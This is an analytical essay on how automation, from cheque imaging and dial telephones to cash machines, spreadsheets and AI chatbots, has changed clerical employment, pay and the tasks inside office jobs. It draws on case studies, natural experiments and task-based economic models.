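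Some of the other work survived because of the law. Banks had to return paper cheques to the bank that issued them, and two-thirds of Cabot's customers exercised their right to have their cancelled cheques back, so clerks continued to pack paper. The survival of the packing and keying jobs did not depend on scarce human judgment. Autor and his colleagues expected the packing jobs to disappear if regulators accepted images of the cheques instead, and the number of keyers to fall as the software improved.

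The department grew from 67 workers handling a million cheques a night in 1988 to 148 handling 2.8 million in 1998, and it made no layoffs. Most of the extra cheques, however, came with smaller banks that Cabot had bought. Clerks had presumably been processing those cheques already, and the study does not cover what happened to them. Growth at one company can hide losses at the companies it absorbs, so a case like this one does not establish a national trend.

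Exceptions processing was upstairs. It received the cheques that needed individual attention, about 3 per cent of the total, such as those that overdrew an account, those the customer had asked the bank to stop and large ones whose signatures needed checking. Each type had its own group of clerks. A customer short of money might write several cheques and then stop them, and three clerks, each knowing only part of what had happened, would search for the same cheque in boxes of thousands. The customer could pay both an overdraft fee and a stop-payment fee without anyone at the bank being able to explain why. About 30 per cent of the staff left every year.

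The vice president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs". His managers asked the clerks what annoyed them about the work, and the clerks proposed dividing it by customer account, so that one person would handle every problem on an account. The bank agreed, gave each clerk 80 hours of training, and made the change while everyone was still using paper. The number of clerks needed for 65,000 exceptions a day fell from 650 to 530. It fell to 470 after pictures replaced the paper and clerks no longer had to search for it.

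Reorganisation removed 120 of the 180 posts and the new technology removed the other 60. An analyst who had estimated the effect of cheque imaging from the hours clerks spent looking for paper would have predicted too small a loss, the opposite of the error optimists usually accuse forecasters of making. The expected arrival of the technology prompted Cabot's managers to re-examine work they had left alone for years, which they might otherwise never have done. When Autor and his colleagues asked why the bank had waited, managers said they had been busy absorbing acquisitions.

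Average pay for the clerks upstairs rose from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour, after inflation. This is the clearest support in any of these cases for the view that machines leave people with better work. The bank also cut the 180 posts through turnover alone. But the Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), the researchers' shorter account, shows that high school graduates had held almost all of those posts, and that the bank now preferred recruits with some college education. This left fewer clerical jobs at the bank for people with only a high school education.

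Autor and his colleagues explain the difference between the floors mainly by how the tasks fit together. A clerk who has just processed a stop-payment order will understand the overdraft it causes, so it helps to give her both tasks. A clerk who removes staples learns nothing that helps her balance a deposit. Managers' preferences also mattered, and some other banks kept their exceptions clerks in narrow jobs after buying the same technology. Competition may eventually favour one arrangement, but the study ended too early to tell.

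### Software robots

Robotic process automation took over some of the data entry that staff still did between systems. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) describes one large user, a British mobile phone company. It started by automating two simple procedures, moving a customer's number to a new SIM card and applying an agreed credit to an account. By April 2015 it had more than 160 software robots, which together completed 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month.

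Some requests that had taken days now took minutes, so customers had less reason to call about their progress, and those calls fell by more than 80 per cent. The company had not automated the calls, and someone rating a call-centre clerk's tasks would not have expected SIM card software to affect them. The company could also double its robots for a product launch and reduce them afterwards, whereas an office of clerks would have needed overtime or temporary staff. Such savings reduce future hiring and need not involve dismissals.

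The same researchers studied Xchanging, a firm that processed paperwork for the London insurance market and had promised its staff that automation would not lead to layoffs. Brokers sent in requests in whatever form suited them, but the software needed a standard template, so clerks copied the details into one. Clerks also took back the cases the software rejected. Language models can now read requests like these and pick out the details.

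### Chatbots, and second thoughts

Euronews' *The 'death' of back-office jobs* (2026) describes AI taking over insurance and banking tasks that used to take people hours or days. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on company announcements to learn how this affects staff. IBM sells AI to other businesses and Klarna was preparing to sell shares, so both had reasons to make their results sound impressive, while a company worried about its unions may prefer to keep quiet.

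IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told the Wall Street Journal in May 2025 that AI agents had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human resources staff. He said the company's total employment had gone up because it had hired more programmers and salespeople. The offices Weinberg studied had also grown while their automated units shrank, and in both cases the new jobs went mostly to people other than those whose work was automated.

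Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two-thirds of its customer service chats and, by its own estimate, the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna calculated that figure from the volume of chats, and it is not a count of dismissals. Outside contractors employed most of Klarna's agents, so any job losses would have been mostly at those companies. In May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and that Klarna would recruit people again so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna kept the assistant, and by November 2025 was equating its work to that of 853 agents. The change was therefore at most a partial retreat, though newspapers reported it as a retreat.

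In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had not properly considered all the business's needs, and told the 45 employees they could keep their jobs.

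Forty-five jobs is a tiny number at a bank with tens of thousands of employees, and a mid-2025 voice bot is a poor guide to what newer systems can do. Part of the bank's mistake was also misjudging how many calls people would still have to answer. The dispute became public because a union challenged the figures. When IBM and Klarna announced their savings, neither said how many of the people affected still worked there a year later, a figure Weinberg had collected from his 18 offices.

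## Natural experiments with single technologies, and what became of the workers

A company that automates an office also grows, merges and goes through booms and recessions, so even a careful case study can't establish how many clerks it would have employed without the machine. Economists can make a better estimate when one technology reaches some places years before others, for reasons that have little to do with the local workers. The places that don't have it yet show roughly what would have happened without it. Economists call this a natural experiment, and one of the largest in clerical work involved telephone operators.

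### Dial telephones, one city at a time

In the early twentieth century, most Americans needed an operator to connect their telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born women with jobs were operators. (AT&T, the dominant telephone company, did not hire Black operators until after 1940.) Dial telephones let callers work the switches at the exchange themselves. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why AT&T took nearly a century to adopt this technology, which was invented in the 1880s. Dials reached 32 per cent of the telephones in AT&T's system by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, and the last manual exchange closed in 1978.

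The slow rollout made it possible to compare cities that had switched with cities that had not. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used an AT&T list and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date the changeovers, then combined the dates with complete census records from 1910 to 1940 for 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920. By 1940, 261 of these cities had switched, usually all at once. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, so the comparison adjusts for population. In the decade before a switch, young women's employment had followed much the same path in cities that were about to switch as in those that were not.

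After a switch to dial, the number of young women working as operators fell immediately by 50 to 80 per cent and did not recover. These local losses were not visible in the national total in the 1920s. The telephone industry had about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, because the network was growing and most telephones still had no dial. By 1940 the total had fallen to 153,000, and young, white, American-born women made up 28 per cent of it, compared with 69 per cent in 1920. Operators still handled long-distance calls, information and emergencies, which required more experience.

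### Newcomers and incumbents

Young women who reached working age after their city had switched were about as likely to have a job as those before them. They worked in different places, as the estimates for white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 show.

| Occupation | Change in share of young women with jobs, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.51 |
| Restaurant worker | +0.81 |
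| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.52 |
| Beauty parlour worker | +0.12 |
| Sales clerk | +0.08 |
| Office machine operator | +0.05 |
| Other office clerk | −0.26 |

The figures for sales clerks and other office clerks are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The older women in this group more often found secretarial work, which paid about as well as switchboard work. Those under 21 were more likely to end up working in restaurants, and the typical pay of the occupations they worked in fell by about 2 per cent.

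The evidence that total employment held up is imprecise. The estimated change in the share of all young women with a job is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points either way, and the lost operator jobs amounted to only 0.66 points. A full recovery fits the estimate best, but the estimate can't rule out that many of the lost jobs were not replaced. Feigenbaum and Gross got similar results for larger cities and for women aged 26 to 35, which makes a full recovery more believable.

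Feigenbaum and Gross also looked for the source of the new jobs. Cheaper or faster telephone service can't explain them, because AT&T usually raised its rates after a switch, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed typists or secretaries before. A doctor might, for example, have hired a stenographer to take patient notes. They conclude that employers found new uses for women whom the telephone company no longer wanted. They could not tell whether women had to accept lower pay to get this work, because the available data could not rule out wage changes of 10 per cent in either direction.

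The recovery also depended on local conditions. In the cities where the first years of the Great Depression were worst, young women's employment did fall after a switch. Cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, which mostly employed men, also absorbed young women less well.

Women who were already operators fared worse. Most women changed their surnames when they married, so ordinary matching between censuses loses track of them. Feigenbaum and Gross instead used family trees that genealogists had built on the website FamilySearch, and traced about 27,000 operators over ten years. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods, and with operators in cities that had not switched.

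Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a reduction of about a third. Few had moved to other telephone company jobs or to private switchboards. Those who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than they could otherwise have expected. Operators over 25 suffered most, because they were the most likely to have made a career of the job. They were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all. The estimated effects on younger operators' chances of working were smaller and less certain.

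A 1933 US Women's Bureau survey, cited by Feigenbaum and Gross, gives some idea of how displaced operators fared in the year after a switch. Of 78 operators, the telephone company had rehired 18 and other employers had hired 33. Many of these women had spent time unemployed and earned less than before.

Dial telephones automated one task in one occupation and did not affect typing, which remained a decent alternative for young women who would otherwise have worked at a switchboard. Language models can do some of the work of typists, record clerks and customer service representatives at the same time, so the experience of the 1930s is weaker evidence that the next cohort will find other office jobs.

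### Cash machines and bank tellers

Bessen made bank tellers the best-known example of an occupation that grew after a machine took over its main task. Cash machines spread across the United States from the 1970s. The number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to the University of Michigan.

Banks needed fewer tellers in each branch, which made branches cheaper to run, so they opened more. According to MX, a company that sells technology to banks, the average urban branch went from 21 tellers to 13. A bank with 100 such branches would have employed 2,100 tellers before the change. With 13 in each branch, it would have needed to open 62 more branches to employ as many. If it had opened 30, it would have had 1,690 tellers, and if it had opened 100, it would have had 2,600.

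The averages of 21 and 13 tellers per branch can't describe the whole country. *The demise of branch banking* (Keil and Ongena, 2024) puts the peak number of US branches at 90,783, in 2009, and 600,000 tellers spread across that many branches would average fewer than seven each. The new branches were also only partly due to cash machines, because states and Congress relaxed legal limits on branching in the 1980s and 1990s. The example shows how employment can grow despite a labour-saving machine, but it doesn't measure how many jobs the machine created.

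The calculation works for any occupation, since employment equals output divided by output per worker:

employment = output ÷ output per worker

Jobs therefore grow only if output grows faster than output per worker. If branches count as the output, the fall from 21 tellers per branch to 13 raised output per teller by 62 per cent, so the number of branches had to grow by more than 62 per cent for teller jobs to increase. AT&T expected the dial to cut the number of operators it needed in large cities by up to 80 per cent, and with a cut that large, calls would have had to increase fivefold to keep them all. At banks in the 1960s, transactions grew faster than output per worker, so jobs increased.

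For most clerks, lower prices are unlikely to raise demand enough to make up for the labour saved. Suppose clerks' pay makes up 10 per cent of the cost of an insurance policy, and new software saves a fifth of their time. The policy then costs 2 per cent less to provide. To keep all its clerks busy, the insurer must sell 25 per cent more policies, and a 2 per cent price cut will rarely raise sales that much. The smaller the clerks' share of the cost, the less a saving on their labour lowers the price, and the more strongly customers have to respond. Demand can also grow because incomes rise or because, as in some of Weinberg's offices, cheaper processing leads to more paperwork.

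Demand for tellers eventually fell. The number of bank branches began to shrink after nearly half a century of growth, and *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, by Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, links the decline to technology. Customers could now deposit a cheque or move money by phone without visiting a branch. eSkill's *Bank teller hiring in 2026* cites a Federal Reserve study that found 19 per cent fewer branches in 2024 than in 2014, and gives the official count of tellers in 2025 as 339,200. That is more than 40 per cent below the rounded figure for 2010. If the number of branches fell by about a fifth over those fifteen years, the number of tellers per branch fell by nearly 30 per cent.

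Optimists who cite teller employment usually end their account around 2010, before the decline, and pessimists can make the opposite case by starting there. Cash machines and banking apps both saved tellers' time, but cash machines made branches cheaper for banks to run, while apps reduced customers' need for them. A forecaster in 2005 who knew exactly which tasks cash machines could do would still have missed the decline, because it depended on how customers would want to bank.

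### Spreadsheets and office software

After spreadsheets arrived, the number of bookkeeping jobs fell and the number of accounting jobs rose. NPR's *Planet Money* reported in 2015 that the United States had about 400,000 fewer bookkeeping and accounting clerks than in 1980, and about 600,000 more accountants. Before spreadsheets, changing one assumption in a budget could take hours of recalculation by hand. Once it took seconds, managers asked for many more versions, and accountants had more to analyse. Demand for bookkeeping had less room to grow. A shop only has to record the sales it makes, so software that posts them faster mostly reduces the time a bookkeeper needs.

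That account fits the demand condition, though two headcounts can't prove it. Total employment grew too, so companies would have hired some of the extra accountants anyway. The official list of occupations also changed more than once after 1980. And displaced bookkeepers might not have qualified for the new accounting jobs, which usually require a degree.

Dillender and Forsythe found a similar divide within office jobs. Their paper, *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, tracks the software mentioned in online advertisements for office and administrative support jobs from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. When a firm began asking for new software in a given job, it also asked for more skills and added tasks that had belonged to higher-level office staff. Advertisements show what employers want, but the people they hire may not match.

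Dillender and Forsythe then compared local labour markets. They predicted each area's software adoption from national trends, since firms may adopt software because local business is good, which would distort a simple comparison. Office employment was about 1 percentage point lower where use of office software was one standard deviation higher, and college graduates in office jobs there earned over 3 per cent more. Since most clerical workers are women, the main beneficiaries were probably women with degrees, though part of the pay increase could come from firms recruiting more capable graduates.

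In the 2019 version of the paper, Dillender and Forsythe also found that total employment and wages in an area rose with software use. They describe these gains as averages that were not shared equally. A clerk without a degree could have fewer office jobs to apply for even in an area that gained jobs overall.

NBER's *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022), a research summary, attributes the fall in office workers' share of employment between 1980 and 2019 to the personal computer. The underlying study supports a narrower claim, because the job advertisements it uses cover only 2007 to 2016 and office employment also fell for reasons other than software.

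### Careers in shrinking occupations

Local averages don't show what happens to individual workers over their careers. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) tracked the earnings of Swedish workers from 1985 to 2013. They used official American handbooks to identify occupations that had lost at least a quarter of their US employment since the mid-1980s. They then compared Swedes who had worked in those occupations in 1985 with workers of similar age, education, income and location whose occupations had not declined.

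The average loss was small. Over 28 years, workers in declining occupations earned about 5 per cent less and spent about 2 per cent less time in work. When Edin and colleagues compared them only with people in similar occupations and industries, the earnings loss fell to about 2 per cent and the loss of working time to about 1 per cent. An earnings loss of 2 to 5 per cent over that period equals seven to seventeen months' average pay. Unemployment accounted for roughly a third of the lost working time and retraining for just under a tenth. Some middle-aged workers also retired slightly early.

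The lowest-paid third in each occupation lost 8 to 11 per cent, or between two and three years' pay. Edin and colleagues suggest that the low-paid lose more because they are more likely to lose their jobs outright, or take longer to find work in another occupation. The simplest economic theory predicts instead that the most skilled workers should lose most. If demand for typists collapses and they all become cashiers, the best typists give up the most valuable skill and may be only average cashiers.

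Their sample includes factory workers as well as clerks, and Sweden had strong unions and spent heavily on retraining. The 2019 version of the study by Edin and colleagues has separate US estimates, which they later called "noisier but similarly modest", so Swedish institutions are probably not the whole explanation. A slow decline gives people time to change occupation or retire, and employers can adjust by hiring less.

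Workers who suddenly lose a job do much worse. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews studies of such workers, many of them American, and reports that earnings losses can last more than a decade. One study found that people aged 55 to 64 who lost jobs around the Great Recession were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44. In another, older workers lost more than twice as much in earnings as younger ones. Education does not reliably protect workers. One study found a wage loss of 20 per cent for workers with bachelor's degrees and 3 per cent for high school dropouts, although another found the opposite pattern.

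These studies are consistent with the Swedish one because they cover only workers who lost their jobs, and many people in a declining occupation never do. How much AI harms today's clerks will therefore depend a good deal on how quickly employers reduce the number of clerks.

### How an occupation shrinks without layoffs

Attrition shrinks a workforce slowly, and official projections for bank tellers show how much it can achieve. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of tellers to fall by 44,700, or 13 per cent, between 2025 and 2035. It also expects about 26,800 openings for tellers every year, because tellers will keep leaving the occupation. The Bureau's *Occupational Separations* defines a separation as a worker moving to a different occupation or leaving the labour force, for example by retiring. The Bureau calculates openings by adding separations to the net change in employment,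 so separations equal openings minus the net change.

| Tellers, 2025–35 | Number |
|---|---|
| Employment in 2025 | 339,200 |
| Projected employment in 2035 | 294,500 |
| Net loss of jobs per year | 4,470 |
| Openings per year | 26,800 |
| Separations per year (26,800 + 4,470) | 31,270 |
| Separations as a share of average employment | 9.9% |

Banks can therefore reach the projected decline by leaving one vacancy in seven unfilled. If they stopped hiring tellers and people kept leaving at the same rate, the decline would take about sixteen months. After ten years, the occupation would be 65 per cent smaller, without banks having to lay anyone off.

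The separation rate also limits how fast banks can cut teller jobs without layoffs, to about 10 per cent a year. Suppose new software let banks manage with half as many tellers within five years. Even with a complete hiring freeze, about 202,000 tellers would remain by then, but the banks would need only 169,600, so they would have to lay off about 32,000 people.

In practice they would probably need layoffs sooner. Some separations are the result of lost jobs, and people may be less likely to quit when there are fewer other jobs. An average rate also doesn't show which workers leave. Turnover among telephone operators ran as high as 40 per cent a year, and at that rate two years without replacements would shrink an exchange's staff by 64 per cent. Preparing an exchange for dial took two to three years, but AT&T couldn't let the staff shrink that much in the meantime because it needed operators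 until the day of the switch. The women who left quickly were mostly young, and the older ones who had stayed lost the most.

When attrition does work, it shifts the harm to people who never get the job. In the teller projection, banks fill 4,470 fewer vacancies a year than they would if the occupation were stable, and nobody can say which applicants would have filled them. Researchers trying to explain the reduced hiring of young workers since 2022 face the same problem. The telephone study is unusual because it could compare whole cohorts of newcomers between cities, and it found that most newcomers did reasonably well.

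### Clerks with the fewest alternatives

If layoffs do come, some clerks will find it much harder than others to recover. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimate how many. For each occupation, they combine a rating of AI exposure (how much of the work AI could do or help with) with an index of how well workers could cope with losing their jobs.

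The index has four equally weighted parts: workers' savings, the share aged 55 or over, the density of jobs where they live, and how closely their skills match those that other occupations need, with more weight for growing occupations. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million work in occupations that score above the median. Many of them are software developers, managers and other professionals. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 per cent of all the workers covered, work in occupations that score in the bottom quarter. About 86 per cent of this group are women.

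Most of the 6.1 million are clerks or secretaries. General office clerks account for 2.5 million, secretaries and administrative assistants for 1.7 million, and medical secretaries for 831,000. The 157,000 payroll and timekeeping clerks have one of the lowest scores for capacity to adapt, at the 15th percentile, and half of their work is exposed to AI.

The total is sensitive to the cutoff. Receptionists, almost a million workers, rank at the 30th percentile and just miss the bottom quarter, while general office clerks, at the 22nd, fall within it. Another version of the research by Manning and Aguirre, which covers 300 occupations instead of 356, gives 3.3 million vulnerable workers. A single large occupation crossing the cutoff could explain most of the difference between the two totals. Clerical and administrative workers predominate in both versions, and that finding is more reliable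 than either total.

Neither version forecasts job losses. The scores are averages for whole occupations, so a 30-year-old secretary with savings gets the same score as a 60-year-old secretary without any. The index relies mostly on studies of people who lost their jobs while related occupations remained stable. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that it may be less informative if AI affects a cluster of related occupations at once. A payroll clerk's skills transfer most easily to bookkeeping and general office work, so if employers are cutting those jobs too, even her low score may be too optimistic.

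## Models and measurements of the tasks inside office jobs

How much of a payroll clerk's remaining work a language model could take over depends on why earlier machines didn't do it. Economists have measured the tasks inside jobs for more than twenty years, and they agree that work in general has become less repetitive. It is much less clear that the surviving jobs have become harder. Optimists usually assume that earlier machines took the easy tasks and left the hard ones, but a task that no programmer could automate may still be easy for most adults.

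### Rules a programmer could write

Autor, Levy and Murnane set out the model behind most of this research in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). In their model, computers replace people in routine mental tasks that follow explicit rules, such as record-keeping and calculation. Computers also make people more valuable in nonroutine tasks such as managing, selling or legal writing, because easier access to information helps those who have to decide what to do with it.

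The model reduces to a formula for output:

output = (routine labour + computers)^(1−β) × (nonroutine labour)^β

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much nonroutine work matters in production. The first bracket adds people and computers together, so an hour of routine work can't earn more than the cost of having a computer do it. The two brackets multiply, so more of one makes the other more valuable. Suppose β is one half and the price of computing falls by half. Pay for routine work also halves. Employers then use four times as much routine work for each hour of nonroutine work, with computers supplying all of the increase. Pay for nonroutine work doubles, and workers who are reasonably good at both kinds switch to it.

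In the model, an industry full of routine work needs fewer people for each unit of output as computers get cheaper, but it also sells more. Autor and colleagues therefore made no firm prediction about whether its share of employment would rise or fall.

The task model in "The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) reflects the technology of its time. The paper classes deciphering the scrawled handwriting on a personal cheque as nonroutine, although most adults can do it easily, because nobody could write down the rules for doing it. It mentions that pattern-recognition software was under development, but such software had played little part in the computerisation it studied. Language models learn from examples, without a programmer writing rules for each task, so work that was hard to automate in 2003 because nobody could specify its rules may no longer be protected.

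### Less routine, but not clearly harder

Autor and colleagues used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a handbook for which government examiners visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations. They measured routine mental work by the rating of how far a job required workers to meet set limits or standards, as in operating a billing machine. They measured nonroutine work by the ratings of mathematics and of responsibility for directing and planning. They attached these ratings to census and survey records from 1960 to 1998 and ranked jobs against those of 1960, so the average worker in 1960 was at the 50th percentile on every measure.

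Routine mental work became more common in the 1960s, then fell from the 53rd percentile in 1970 to the 44th in 1998, while directing and planning rose from the 51st to the 62nd. The shift was larger among women, whose average for directing and planning rose from the 28th percentile to the 60th. Tasks changed most in industries that adopted computers quickly. There was no significant link between computer adoption and task changes in the 1960s, before computers could have had much effect. That timing supports the model, although firms may have bought computers as part of reorganisations they had already planned.

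Most of this change came from changes in how many people worked in each occupation. An economy with fewer typists and more managers does less routine work even if the typists' tasks stay the same. To measure changes within occupations, Autor and colleagues compared the examiners' ratings in the 1977 and 1991 editions of the handbook.

| Kind of task | Change from shifts between occupations | Change within occupations |
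|---|---|---|
| Routine mental | −4.26 | −2.76 |
| Routine manual | −2.81 | +0.74 |
| Mathematics | +3.05 | −0.39 |
| Directing and planning | +4.85 | +0.58 |

The figures are in percentile points per decade. The first column covers 1980 to 1998, and the second applies the change in ratings to the same period. Occupations lost routine mental work, and those where computer use spread fastest lost the most. But the average occupation gained very little directing and planning, and its mathematical content fell slightly. These figures contradict *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which describes the move away from routine work as happening overwhelmingly within occupations.

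A better-known estimate has the same problem. Autor and colleagues attribute almost 40 per cent of computers' contribution to the demand for graduates since 1980 to changes in tasks within occupations. They calculated this share from the task changes their statistical model links to computers. The task changes examiners recorded within occupations added nothing to the demand for graduates.

The examiners may have missed some change. They did not re-rate occupations that employed about a quarter of workers, and Autor and colleagues assumed no change in those. Descriptions of individual occupations can also suggest a bigger change than the averages do. In 1976, the government's careers handbook said that secretaries typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. By 2000, it said they trained new staff, did research on the internet and took on work "once reserved for managerial and professional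 staff".

More detailed sources also show that work changed within occupations. Alexandra Spitz-Oener's *Technical Change, Job Tasks, and Rising Educational Demands* (2006) used surveys that asked German employees what they did at work. It found that occupations had become more complex since 1979, especially those that had computerised fastest. *The Evolution of Work in the United States* (2020), by Enghin Atalay and colleagues, analysed the text of newspaper job advertisements from 1950 to 2000. It found that a substantial part of the move away from routine tasks had taken place within individual job titles. Advertisements may exaggerate, but German employees and American employers are unlikely to have exaggerated in the same direction.

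The evidence is therefore fairly good that surviving occupations became less routine, but mixed on whether they became more demanding. These categories don't adequately describe the work of the payroll clerk who reads a supervisor's confused email. Her task is nonroutine by definition, but it takes little mathematics and no authority over anyone, so the handbook's ratings would barely reflect it.

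### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Autor and Thompson start from two clerical occupations that computers affected in much the same way, with opposite results.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employment in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Typical hourly pay in 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Typical hourly pay in 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

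After inflation, accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 per cent while their number fell by 32 per cent. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13 per cent and their number rose by 175 per cent.

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference between accounting clerks and inventory clerks to the tasks each group kept. Software took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, who still had to solve problems that required training. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that had required the most knowledge, such as computing prices and compiling inventories, and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

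Their model assumes that workers must be able to do every task in their job that machines don't do, so only people who can do the hardest remaining task can enter the occupation. If software removes easy tasks, the people who qualify spend more of their time on work that few others can do, and their pay rises. If it removes the hard tasks, more people qualify, and competition among them pushes pay down. An occupation can therefore grow because it has become worse paid and easier to enter, so a steady or rising headcount does not show that the work still needs scarce skills.

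To test this on 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson measured expertise by the rarity of the words in official task descriptions. "Elasticity" and "pernicious" are both uncommon, but only "elasticity" counts as an expert word, because it turns up mainly in economics while writers use "pernicious" on any subject. Autor and Thompson then compared each occupation's tasks in 1977 and 2018, using software that matches sentences by meaning. By 2018, file clerks, for example, entered data into computer systems instead of operating a keypunch, but only about 13 per cent of their 1977 tasks had disappeared.

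Across all occupations, pay rose and employment fell where expertise rose. Clerical work gained more expertise than any of the other eleven broad groups of occupations, which is good evidence for the claim that the surviving roles involve harder work. But the gain was small, at about 0.03 of a standard deviation per decade, or 0.12 over the 38 years. By Autor and Thompson's estimates, a change of that size goes with pay about 2 per cent higher and employment about 6 per cent lower than otherwise. Accounting clerks are a vivid example but far from typical of clerks.

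The measure can underrate office work that requires judgment. Managers as a group score highly, but the better-paid managerial occupations tend to score lower than the rest. Autor and Thompson attribute this to vague task descriptions like "improve efficiency". Deciding whether to believe a driver who disputes his hours would probably also score poorly, since it takes judgment but can be described without rare words.

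Autor and Thompson acknowledge another explanation for the fall in the number of accounting clerks. If companies need only a limited amount of bookkeeping, software that makes each clerk more productive will reduce the number of clerks even if plenty of people are qualified. Four occupations, including telephone operators and office machine operators, fit the model badly because their employment collapsed. The model assumes that every job contains some simple tasks that machines can't do, and a switchboard operator's job may have had too few such tasks.

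Average pay in an occupation can rise without the people already in it earning more. Autor and Thompson could not tell how much of the change in average pay came from raises and how much from employers hiring different people. In *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues studied technologies that complement workers instead of replacing them. They found that earnings rose for newcomers to the affected jobs but fell for those already there, mainly white-collar, older and better-paid workers, whose experience was with the previous technology.

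### Why some tasks stay together

Autor and Thompson assume that one person does all the tasks left in a job. In practice, employers choose how to divide the work, as Cabot Bank did with its cheques. Garicano, Li and Wu, in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that the effect of AI on an occupation depends on how much it costs to separate the tasks AI can do from the rest. If separating them costs little, the employer gives those tasks to the machine and needs less of the worker's time. If it costs a lot, the worker keeps the whole job and uses the machine as a tool.

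Briefly's *AI threatens jobs that can be 'unbundled'* summarises reasons why separating the tasks in a job can be expensive. One person may have to accept liability for the whole result, doing one task may make the worker better at another, or several tasks may depend on the same background knowledge. Cabot Bank's upstairs clerks needed such knowledge to sort out a customer's account, whereas the deposit tasks downstairs were easy to separate.

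The same three economists use radiologists as an example in their book *Messy Jobs* (2026), which Chicago Booth Review discusses. A radiologist reads scans, but also checks them against the patient's history, decides how urgent they are and signs the report. American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, but hospitals are still short of radiologists. Some of that shortage comes from an ageing population needing more scans, rather than from the difficulty of dividing the job. Few clerical occupations have similar growth in demand.

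In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) give a different reason why partial automation may be good for workers. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, an example of how one bad part can ruin a product however good the others are. Their model multiplies the qualities of the tasks together, and a worker who hands one task to a machine has more time for the others.

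Suppose a clerk divides eight hours equally between two tasks, the quality of each equals the hours she gives it, and the value of her work is the two qualities multiplied together. Her work is worth 4 × 4 = 16. If a machine does the first task equally well, she can spend all eight hours on the second, and the work is worth 4 × 8 = 32. If the machine is only half as good as she was, the total stays at 2 × 8 = 16, and her employer has no reason to buy it. A slightly better machine is worth buying if it is cheap enough. A machine that improves gradually can therefore change jobs suddenly, and the fact that employers have long ignored it is weak evidence about what they will do next.

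Gans and Goldfarb conclude that ratings of AI exposure overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way, because the ratings add up tasks one at a time. Their argument applies better to radiology than to payroll. Once a payslip is correct, spending more time on it doesn't improve it, so a payroll manager whose clerks have spare time is more likely to assign more employees' pay to each clerk and hire fewer clerks.

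According to *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, keeping the most expert job whole may also eliminate the less expert job that used to include the automated task. Typists lost work in a similar way once managers had personal computers. With language models, an accountant could take back work that now goes to a clerk, and the accountant's job would look like a success for bundling even though the clerk had lost work.

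Employers can also redesign a service so that it no longer needs the human skill. Autor, Levy and Murnane point out that cash machines took over much of a teller's work although they could neither verify a signature nor chat while counting out the money. Banks did not have to automate signature checks, because a customer with a card and a code does not need to sign. A list of a clerk's tasks that a machine can't do may therefore include some that customers would not miss.

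### Two centuries of patents

All this evidence comes from the computer age, when clerks were already among the main targets of automation. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues went back much further in *Technology and Labor Markets* (2025). They collected patents from 1850 to 2024 and had a language model describe the tasks of the occupations in each census, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026). They counted a task as exposed to a technology when its description closely resembled the text of a patent for that technology.

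Since 1910, occupations with more exposure have generally grown more slowly, but exposure limited to a few of an occupation's tasks has tended to help employment. Liu and colleagues give two reasons: workers can put their effort into the remaining tasks, and better technology can increase demand for labour across the sector. This is the best long-run support for the optimists' argument, but it probably does not extend to a technology that does most of a clerk's tasks.

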